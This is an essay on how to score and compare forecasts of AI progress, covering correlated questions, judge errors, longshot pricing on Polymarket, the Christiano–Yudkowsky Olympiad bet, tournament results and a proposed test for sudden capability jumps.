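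Even a correlation of 0.1 between rare events can make the number that happen vary widely. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of fast AI progress. If it comes, each of 100 events has a 19% chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 1.5% chance. The average is 5%, so a forecaster who says 5% for every event is perfectly calibrated, and the correlation is about 0.1. In a fast year, around 19 of the events happen. A judge who assumed the outcomes were independent would put the chance of 19 or more at about one in two million, and would conclude that 5% was far too low. The actual chance, before anyone knows whether progress will be fast, is 11%. In a slow year only one or two events happen, and the same forecasts look far too high.

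Outcomes in a batch can also be negatively correlated. If ten candidates are standing in an election and a forecaster gives each a 10% chance, exactly one will win, so the forecaster will look perfectly calibrated even if one candidate was certain to win.

The design effect is only a rough guide, because it describes the variance of a count, not the full likelihood ratio. A forecaster who stated in advance how the outcomes depended on one another could also earn credit for getting that right. Few do, so a judge who multiplies the likelihood ratios as if the questions were independent will usually be much too confident.

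### When the wording decides

In a 2016 survey, AI experts estimated when a program would beat human novices at half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. Asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of this, they answered five, which meant 2021. A reader of the EfficientZero discussion remarked that the new result resembled this target, and gwern replied that the survey apparently did not define a novice. A rough scaling from the published curve put EfficientZero at about 30% of a professional tester's score after 20 minutes. That might or might not beat a beginner, so whether the forecast was right could depend on which novice the judge chose for the comparison.

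Other details of the same result could decide a question just as easily. With 200 million frames of play, DQN had a mean score of 220% but a median of 96%, so it was above the human level by the mean and below it by the median. Yudkowsky described EfficientZero as learning from 100,000 frames, but the benchmark allows 100,000 actions, or 400,000 frames. A question limited to 100,000 frames would therefore have excluded the result he had in mind.

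The choice of harness raises the same problem for newer tests. A question about whether GPT-6 Astra would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would need to name the harness, because the model did so with only one of the two harnesses. Deadlines matter too, because scores can rise so fast that a few weeks' difference changes the answer. People also disputed the wording of Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet.

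Small changes in a threshold matter proportionally more for unlikely events. If a result follows a bell curve, lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation raises a 50% chance to 60%, but it nearly doubles a 1% chance, to 1.9%. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give an unlikely event probabilities that differ by almost a factor of two because they read the question differently.

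Mistakes by the judge have a similar effect. If an event has a true chance p and the judge gets the resolution wrong with probability e, then

chance of a "yes" = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The first term covers events that happened and that the judge recorded correctly, and the second covers events that didn't happen but that the judge recorded as happening. With p = 1% and e = 1%, both terms are 0.99%, so the judge will record a "yes" about 2% of the time, and half of those records will be false.

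| True chance | Chance of a "yes" with 1% errors | Share of "yes" records that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 91% |

An error rate that makes no difference to a forecast of 50% therefore doubles the apparent frequency of a 1% event. It can also make the less accurate forecaster look better. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1%, another says 1%, and the first is right. The judge will record a "yes" on about 1.1% of the questions, and after about 183 questions, on average, the record will favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. More questions make this worse, because the judge keeps making errors at the same rate.

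Nearly all the error comes from false "yes" records, since missing 1% of the events that happen lowers a 1% frequency only to 0.99%. A judge who checks every apparent surprise twice will remove most of this error, even if they spend little time on questions where nothing seems to have happened. Until then, a careful forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance should answer 2%, because the score depends on what the judge records.

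### Prices at long odds

Betting markets are an alternative to individual forecasters, but their prices can overstate the chance of unlikely events. Gamblers have long paid too much for outsiders, so bets on unlikely outcomes return less on average than bets on likely ones, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. When a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens sells for 3 cents, the event may therefore have less than a 3% chance.

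The largest recent test covers Polymarket, an online market where people trade such contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until the market resolved.

| How they averaged the returns | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
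|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every group of related contracts counts equally | +4.1% | +0.39% |

The bottom row reverses the usual result for longshots. Polymarket groups related questions, such as one for each candidate in an election, and some groups contain more than a hundred contracts. Longshots in the larger groups tended to do worse, so they pull down the average when every contract counts separately. This is an example of the dependence problem in real data. The 19.3% loss is also uncertain because a few heavily traded events dominate it. Its 95% interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

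Buyers can lose money on cheap contracts even when those contracts pay out more often than their prices imply. When every contract counted equally, contracts bought below 10 cents paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, yet buyers lost 6.3%. In an invented example, one contract costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of paying out, so it loses half its price on average. Another costs 8 cents and has a 9% chance, so it gains 12.5% on average. The average return on the two is a loss of about 19%, even though their average price is a quarter of a percentage point below their average chance of paying out. A forecaster interested in 1% events would need the returns broken down by price within the under-10-cent group.

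The bias also differs by subject. Longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency whether contracts or dollars were weighted equally, but not in sports. In technology, the category closest to forecasts about AI, they lost 20.7% with contracts weighted equally and 18.9% with dollars weighted equally, but only the first estimate has an interval that excludes zero.

One possible reason for overpriced longshots is that correcting them ties up money. Suppose that an event has a true chance of 1% and the market will resolve in two years. Anyone who thinks the price is too high can buy the opposite contract, which pays a dollar if the event does not happen. If savings earn 4% a year and money in the market earns nothing, this is worth doing only if the opposite contract costs less than

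0.99 ÷ 1.04² ≈ 0.915

dollars. The price of the event itself could therefore stay as high as 8.5 cents without giving anyone a reason to bet against it. With one month to go, the same calculation gives 1.3 cents. Long-dated questions about transformative AI are just where this distortion would be worst.

So far, the Polymarket data don't support this explanation. For some events, sellers can back several contracts with the same money. In a race with three candidates, one dollar can back a contract on each, since only one of them will pay. If a shortage of cash kept longshots overpriced, buyers should lose less in these events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers lost more, 7.8% against 5.9% in other events, when contracts counted equally. But this compares different kinds of events, and it tests how much cash sellers need rather than how long they must leave it in the market.

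The time left before settlement does seem to matter in one narrow case, bets on a single day's highest temperature. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that longshots were overpriced mainly when settlement was still far off. In the last 12 hours, the larger error was that favourites were overpriced. Traders losing interest probably explains little of this, because these markets don't last long.

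A market price of 3% for a sudden leap in AI could therefore come from traders who believe the probability is 1%, and the possible gap widens as the deadline gets further away. Cutting every low price by a fifth, to match the average loss per dollar on Polymarket, would be no safer than leaving prices unadjusted, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the subject and on how the contracts are counted.

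## What resolved forecasts show

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad avoids some of these problems, because both men gave a number in advance and the contest takes place every summer. The world's best school students get six problems, each worth seven points, over two days, and the highest scorers win gold medals.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano set out the terms of the bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem, which under his rules was usually problem six. Yudkowsky had said the chance of gold was at least 16%. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would have given both men more to gain. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly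 16%.

At these numbers, a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, and four years without one would earn Christiano an eighth of a bit. Someone who starts at even odds between the two forecasters should move to 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky (about 67%) after a gold medal, but only to about 52% for Christiano without one.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, and going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by 2.3, so he treated the contest as worth about one bit on these larger questions too. These numbers also determine what failure should have done. If x is his probability of a hard takeoff after four years without gold, then

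0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × x = 30%

which gives x ≈ 28.3%. Failure would have moved him by less than two percentage points.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their experimental language models had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither solved problem six, the hardest, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for solving the hardest problem, so this outcome doesn't favor either forecaster.

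### What "built before" meant

The bet's wording could have caused trouble because Yudkowsky had originally spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain how he would judge the bet.

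Christiano required a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July 2025. The developers had to write the software, assemble the computers and choose which version to use by then. They could not adjust the AI after seeing the problems, or run a hundred attempts and report the best. The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and partial solutions received no credit. Christiano would trust an attempt made within a week of the contest unless something suggested that the developers had changed the system after a failure, and he would be more suspicious of later attempts.

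Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version of the question that let developers attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Against that 10%, Yudkowsky's 16% would have scored only 0.68 bits, so about a third of his credit depended on the deadline. Christiano would have given a much higher probability to a version that allowed attempts at any past Olympiad. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a late attempt, the two had not been predicting the same event.

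The announcements came soon enough to make most of this unnecessary. One reader of the original post thought that OpenAI's result did not yet meet the bet's standards but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it met Yudkowsky's original wording. The Manifold price was 45% shortly before the result. According to a later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, it rose to 93% before the market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

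Christiano had already described his mistakes in the Manifold comment. In 2021 his first reaction was that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. Within a week, without any news about AI, he raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He blamed a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and thought this and a wish for consistency had kept his final estimate too low. But he did not think these were the main reasons for his error. Public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected, meaning he had given progress that fast only about a 10% chance.

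He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had chosen the forecast he most disagreed with. Losing on a forecast chosen this way doesn't show that his others were equally bad.

### How much the gold medal revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) urges caution for a different reason, arguing that the problems were a poor test of the systems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. The five that the systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, while the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Most years have two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

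AI systems could already solve problems like these five. In May 2025, Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national competition. The year before, Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved four Olympiad problems, one of them rated 40. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model released before the 2025 contest, solved the problem rated 25 in four tries and got much of the credit on two others. The experimental systems had almost no chance to show a new ability, because five of the problems were no harder than ones AI had solved before and the other was far harder. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was reliability, because each system submitted one proof per problem and all five were free of logical gaps.

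This argument is about what people learned in July 2025. The bet is about what the two men predicted in 2022, so Yudkowsky still gets the full bit. The surprise in an event with probability p is log₂(1 ÷ p) bits. The medal carried 3.6 bits of surprise for someone who still gave gold an 8% chance, and about 1.2 bits for someone who accepted the market's 45%. Most of the surprise had therefore arrived before the contest, through results like AlphaProof's.

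Luck with the problems matters more in assigning credit. If one of the medium problems had been hard instead, the same systems might have solved only four, which wins gold in some years but not in others. Christiano had allowed for such luck. He thought gold would most likely come from a traditional theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, in a year when the problems happened to suit it. He thought such a program might solve the two easiest problems, geometry problems, and certain kinds of equations and inequalities, and he estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging things.

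He was partly right about the details. The hardest problem of 2025 was in combinatorics, and the systems failed to solve it. Harmonic, a company whose model writes formal proofs, also solved the other five. But general language models reached gold too, by writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which was not the route he had thought most likely.

Some readers thought even one bit was too much. One would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 instead of 2, because neither man had put much effort into the question. The same reader would have given more credit for gold in 2022 than in 2025. The outcome tests a few hours of thought by each man. Christiano largely agreed with these readers and said it would be reasonable not to change one's views much either way.

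The bet is also a poor test of the "rarely" prior. Christiano wrote in advance that it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in theorem proving had been low. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. The two had looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bold forecast too, but they found nothing that would resolve in time.

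### The 2022 tournament

A larger set of resolved forecasts comes from the tournament on threats to humanity in which experts and superforecasters failed to change one another's minds. The organisers asked 169 people 172 questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that had resolved, including four outcomes in AI. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU uses exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

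| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters gave the four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, or six bits, in favour of the experts. This greatly overstates the evidence, because the same improvements in language models drove all four outcomes. If the correlation between them were 0.5, they would count as about 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio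 would fall to roughly 5 to 1.

Christiano's 8% for gold was close to the experts' 8.6%. On that event he lost to Yudkowsky by one bit but beat the superforecasters by 1.8 bits. A reader's forecast of 30%, given in reply to Christiano's post, scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's, and an early Manifold price of 40% scored 1.3 bits better. These comparisons are approximate because the questions had slightly different rules and deadlines. They suggest that Yudkowsky's forecast was good but not unusual. Christiano had felt uneasy about taking the more contrarian side, and one participant guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%.

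The same groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

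The forecasts for carbon capture were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this time they were less accurate. Possibly, people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress speeds up and less accurate when it stalls. Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

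Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the rules' success to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

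This complicates the lesson of the four AI questions, because people who underestimate progress may have failed to believe a steep but steady trend rather than missed a jump. If so, they would forecast better by trusting the trend more, which is closer to Christiano's advice than to the "often" prior. The Olympiad is the exception among the four, because Christiano could find almost no earlier trend there to extrapolate.

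Accuracy on these questions is also little help in deciding whom to trust on larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

An earlier experiment showed a similar pattern in AI forecasts. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups' predictions of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters hired through the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

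### A panel that progress overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. Differences between them accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other half.

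AI progress has already outpaced some of these forecasts. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

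A reader pointed out that this jump came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. The new model added two to that total. Chance also matters with so few problems, since a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. But the question asked for the best score, so it will resolve at 33% or higher even if luck played a part.

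In April and May 2026, the panel also predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. The survey used measurements from METR, which times skilled people on tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

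The experts did expect fast growth. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, so their forecast implied that the record would double roughly every seven months. It more than doubled within three weeks of the survey's opening. But METR adds a point to the series only when it tests a new model, so a record can stand for months and then rise in one step. Determining whether this was a jump would require comparing the new point with the trend in earlier records, as the AI Impacts researchers did, and not just with the last record.

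Panel members have also revised their longer-range forecasts. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the superforecasters now expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. For example, their median date for 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

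### Why early results look one-sided

A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time during the year, but it can't prove too high until the year ends, because a better model might still appear. So nearly all the errors visible in October will be underestimates, even if half the forecasts turn out to be too high.

One such failure comes from a small market on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score by the end of the year would be at least 90%, and thought 60–70% the most likely range. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test. Anyone who had given a score of at least 90% a 20% chance in May would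 have scored 2.3 bits better than the market. The result is striking, but the question was one of many in a survey, and only the complete set can show whether the traders' 4% forecasts were generally too low.

The previous year's survey provides a complete set of resolved forecasts. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical of rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

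| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
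| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

Some of the forecasts for the year were too high and others too low. These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than those in the 2022 tournament, although they were forecasting only one year ahead instead of two or three. Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, even though FrontierMath scores had been at 2% just before OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%.

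Some forecasters missed on Cybench because they relied on a general impression that the test was hard and did not extend the trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, which might suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. On revenue, the survey gave a partly outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI puts the real figure at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected baseline gives $19.2 billion, far below the result, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

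Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the overestimate. Epoch AI doubted that they had held scores down, because earlier studies had found errors in only 5–10% of the problems. OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 16% of the whole set. A model that had not seen the answers might have been unable to score much above 84%, so a forecast of 88% may have overestimated how many problems could be passed as well as how much AI would improve.

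The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question. Forecasters had expected models to struggle to devise new threats, and paid less attention to whether models might help beginners with existing ones.

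People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Short-run accuracy did not distinguish the two camps in the 2022 tournament either.

A different set of AI forecasts, on Metaculus, included some very large overestimates. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, when a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only a fifth of the values below the median would also have been below the 10th percentile. The forecasters were therefore too confident about at least some of the progress they expected.

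### A hundred innovations from 1967

Overconfidence about progress was common long before modern AI. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included personal pagers, perhaps even two-way pocket phones, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. If "very likely" means a probability of 90–95%, 90 to 95 of the innovations should have arrived, but about 45 did.

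The log score shows how costly that confidence was. Suppose that Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation 92.5%, the middle of the range. Each success costs them log₂(1 ÷ 0.925) ≈ 0.11 bits and each failure log₂(1 ÷ 0.075) ≈ 3.74 bits, so their total penalty is

45 × 0.11 + 55 × 3.74 ≈ 211 bits

A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% every time would lose exactly 100 bits. Kahn and Wiener would finish about 111 bits behind.

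Correlation between the innovations can't explain a shortfall of 47 or 48 successes. If the outcomes were independent, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of 2.6. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair would raise it to about 14.6, and the shortfall would still be more than three standard deviations.

A reader in 1967 who dismissed the whole list would still have been wrong 45 times. The list supports the "rarely" prior only in that the specific advances enthusiasts predict arrive less often than they expect. It provides little evidence about how suddenly the 45 successes came, since an innovation can appear on schedule after decades of steady improvement. It also leaves out the innovations that Kahn and Wiener never thought of, which would be the best evidence for the "often" prior.

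### The experts who dismissed flight and nuclear energy

People who distrust confident forecasts often tell stories about the opposite mistake, in which experts underestimate how soon a technology will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine", and soon afterwards Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The third example is usually Fermi, who called a chain reaction a "remote" possibility. Toby Ord and Yudkowsky have both used stories like these to argue that even leading experts can fail to see that a technology is close.

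The essay *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to them, objects that the stories are a selected sample and that the usual versions omit important details. Wright's remark is known only because he repeated it in a 1908 speech, as a joke about his failings as a prophet. He was recalling his discouragement after a disappointing season of glider trials, not publishing a considered forecast. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, and he was right about that method, which used far more energy than it released. He was wrong if he meant that no other method would ever work.

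Fermi's 10% is an even weaker example of dismissal. A forecaster who had said 50% would have scored 2.3 bits better, which is a modest amount of evidence from one event.

Selection also distorts the record of experts as a group. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and are right about 990 of them. Their ten mistakes can fill a chapter on famous errors, while few people remember the 990 ideas that failed. If the experts had been right only 900 times, the chapter would look much the same, because its author would still pick the ten best stories. Kahn and Wiener's list is better evidence than the anecdotes, even though it covers only two forecasters' choices, because they fixed all 100 entries before anyone knew which would come true.

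## Designing a test that could separate the two priors

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours in 2021 looking for AI forecasts they could set down in advance, as Kahn and Wiener had done with their list. They ended up with a single bet on a mathematics contest.

### Why they agreed on so few bets

Christiano was willing to bet on almost any quantity. He suggested benchmark scores, robotics, the sizes of various industries and the economic value of language models, and invited Yudkowsky to name others. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people who reason as Christiano does. Christiano thought that anyone who believed this should be happy to bet against him.

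Yudkowsky expected most such bets to fall through, because each man thought his own view fitted ordinary trends, and both would check the same trends before answering. For example, he predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. But if someone collected figures on this, he said, Christiano would extend the trend and make the same prediction, so they would have nothing to bet on.

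Shared data can erase a large disagreement. Let one forecaster start with a belief as strong as if they had seen 20 cases with one jump, and another as if they had seen 20 cases with three. Their forecasts for the next case are 5% and 15%. Then both study the same 180 past cases, 18 of which had jumps:

(1 + 18) ÷ (20 + 180) = 9.5%

(3 + 18) ÷ (20 + 180) = 10.5%

If 10.5% is right, a judge would need about 5,300 independent outcomes, on average, to favour it over 9.5% by 20 to 1.

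Yudkowsky was more interested in bets where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, and Christiano expected to beat them on most questions about machine learning. But such a bet would mainly test Christiano's knowledge of the field. Yudkowsky often did not disagree with the superforecasters. For example, when they gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he did not dispute it.

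Testing the priors themselves requires writing down what each one implies before anyone looks at the data. The simplest way is to use a single chance of a jump for every measure under each prior, such as 5% under the "rarely" prior and 15% under the "often" prior. Christiano and Yudkowsky could also make their own forecasts.

### Cotra's basket

Cotra proposed that Christiano and Yudkowsky choose N performance measures and bet on whether, within two or three years, more than K of them would rise above the trend relating a model's size to its performance. Christiano expected a model ten times larger to perform about as well as the trend predicted, while Yudkowsky thought new ideas could push performance above it.

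A basket of measures suits Yudkowsky's view better than a single measure. He said he could not have named Go in 2015 as the trend about to break, so he would have needed to bet on a portfolio. Christiano said they could bet on any measure of how much breaks upwards. Yudkowsky accepted the idea in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms. He was nervous about how Christiano would define a break, and expected both of them to base their probabilities on how often trends had broken before.

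He also worried about measures that developers train towards. He expects these to stay on trend even as they become less accurate measures of ability. If a set of popular benchmarks showed no sudden jumps, that would therefore fit his view almost as well as Christiano's.

Betting money caused another problem. Yudkowsky wanted to buy insurance against upward breaks at a price he considered too low, but Cotra did not see why Christiano's view required him to sell below the market price. Christiano said he would probably give better than market odds on sharp rises in share prices, but that in a bet for dollars he would also consider how much a dollar would be worth in each possible future. Scoring the forecasts in bits avoids this problem.

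### Choosing the measures

Someone who makes no forecasts should draw the measures at random from a published catalogue, then publish the list. Nobody may drop a measure later because it turned out to be dull.

Part of the basket should be secret tests, to address Yudkowsky's worry about training. A new test normally has no past trend, but the organisers can create one by running it on older models that are still available. Blind ratings by people are another possibility. Cotra suggested betting on how much sense language models seem to make to human readers, which Yudkowsky thought would be harder to fake but harder to measure.

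The organisers also need to record how crowded each field is, in researchers and dollars, before any results arrive. In 2021 Christiano gave a rough ordering, from least to most crowded: learning Atari games with little play, language models in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language models in 2021, and computer vision in 2021. But when Yudkowsky asked about machine translation, neither man knew how many people worked on it. Yudkowsky guessed there might be 300 programmers worldwide, most of them making small adjustments.

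How crowded a field is affects whether smooth progress in it counts as evidence. Yudkowsky pointed out that if Christiano could excuse a leap in Atari because few people cared about it, then smooth progress on other neglected benchmarks was not evidence for Christiano's view either. If the two priors disagree only about crowded fields, including neglected benchmarks in the test can't help separate them.

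### Defining a jump

Christiano's own estimates for Go show why the definition has to come first. He initially put AlphaGo Zero about six years ahead of the earlier trend, using a scale of playing strength based on handicap stones, and then said he would grant about five. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched for a scale that made the past look predictable, though Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. Christiano then tried Elo ratings. The program stood about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, and the old rate was about 200 points a year:

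3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress in 5 years, or 11 years ahead

He lowered this to seven to nine years to account for faster hardware and for games between versions of the same program, which tend to inflate ratings. He finally settled on about ten years. Under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, the program would count as a jump on some of these estimates but not others.

Under one possible fixed rule, the judge converts percentage scores to log-odds and most other measures to logarithms, then fits a straight line to at least ten past readings. Nobody may switch to another curve afterwards. A new reading counts as a jump if it is at least two years of progress ahead of the line and too high for ordinary scatter to explain.

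The second condition needs a strict limit. If the judge takes eight readings of each measure over two years, and ordinary scatter carries 2.5% of readings over the limit, the chance of at least one false jump is

1 − 0.975^8 ≈ 18%

so noise alone would produce more jumps than the "often" prior predicts. With a limit that scatter exceeds once in 1,000 readings, the chance falls below 1%. Short histories also make extrapolation less reliable. With five yearly readings, the typical error of a forecast two years ahead is 1.7 times the scatter around the line, and with ten it is 1.3 times.

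The two-year threshold is much lower than the ones AI Impacts used because very large jumps are too rare for a short test. At the 0.16% annual rate in Sempere's sample, 60 technologies would produce only about 0.3 big jumps in three years. The 5% and 15% used here are illustrative figures for smaller jumps, not estimates from historical data.

Where developers publish the compute they used, the judge should also plot performance against compute. Shulman said a world that fit Yudkowsky's view would have huge kinks in the error curves for programming or university mathematics problems, caused by a local discovery rather than greater inputs, and a graph of performance against time can't distinguish between those causes.

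### Sealed forecasts and a judge

Forecasters should submit their numbers before they see anyone else's. When Christiano said how far he expected prices to fall after automation halved the labour in an industry, Yudkowsky complained that he could no longer form an independent estimate, so they began hiding their numbers behind spoiler tags. Yudkowsky also suggested that a prediction should count for neither side if both had endorsed it in advance. Scoring in bits does this automatically, because identical forecasts get the same score.

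The judge needs to practice applying the rules. Yudkowsky tried this with an invented case in which DeepMind releases a translation program in 2023. The program matches the previous best system with a twelfth of the compute, but the comparison uses a year-old baseline, and the new program includes an extra technique. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's translation was by then, what the new program cost to run, and whether its market was large compared with the cost of developing it. Yudkowsky then noticed that he had typed "inference" (running a model) where he meant training, which would have changed the question. A few invented cases like this would expose most gaps in the rules while they are still easy to fix.

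### Sixty measures

With 60 independent measures, a 5% chance of a jump in each gives three jumps on average, and a 15% chance gives nine. If Cotra's K is set at six, the "often" prior wins the bet when there are seven or more jumps. The probability of that is about 3% if the true chance per measure is 5%, and about 82% if it is 15%.

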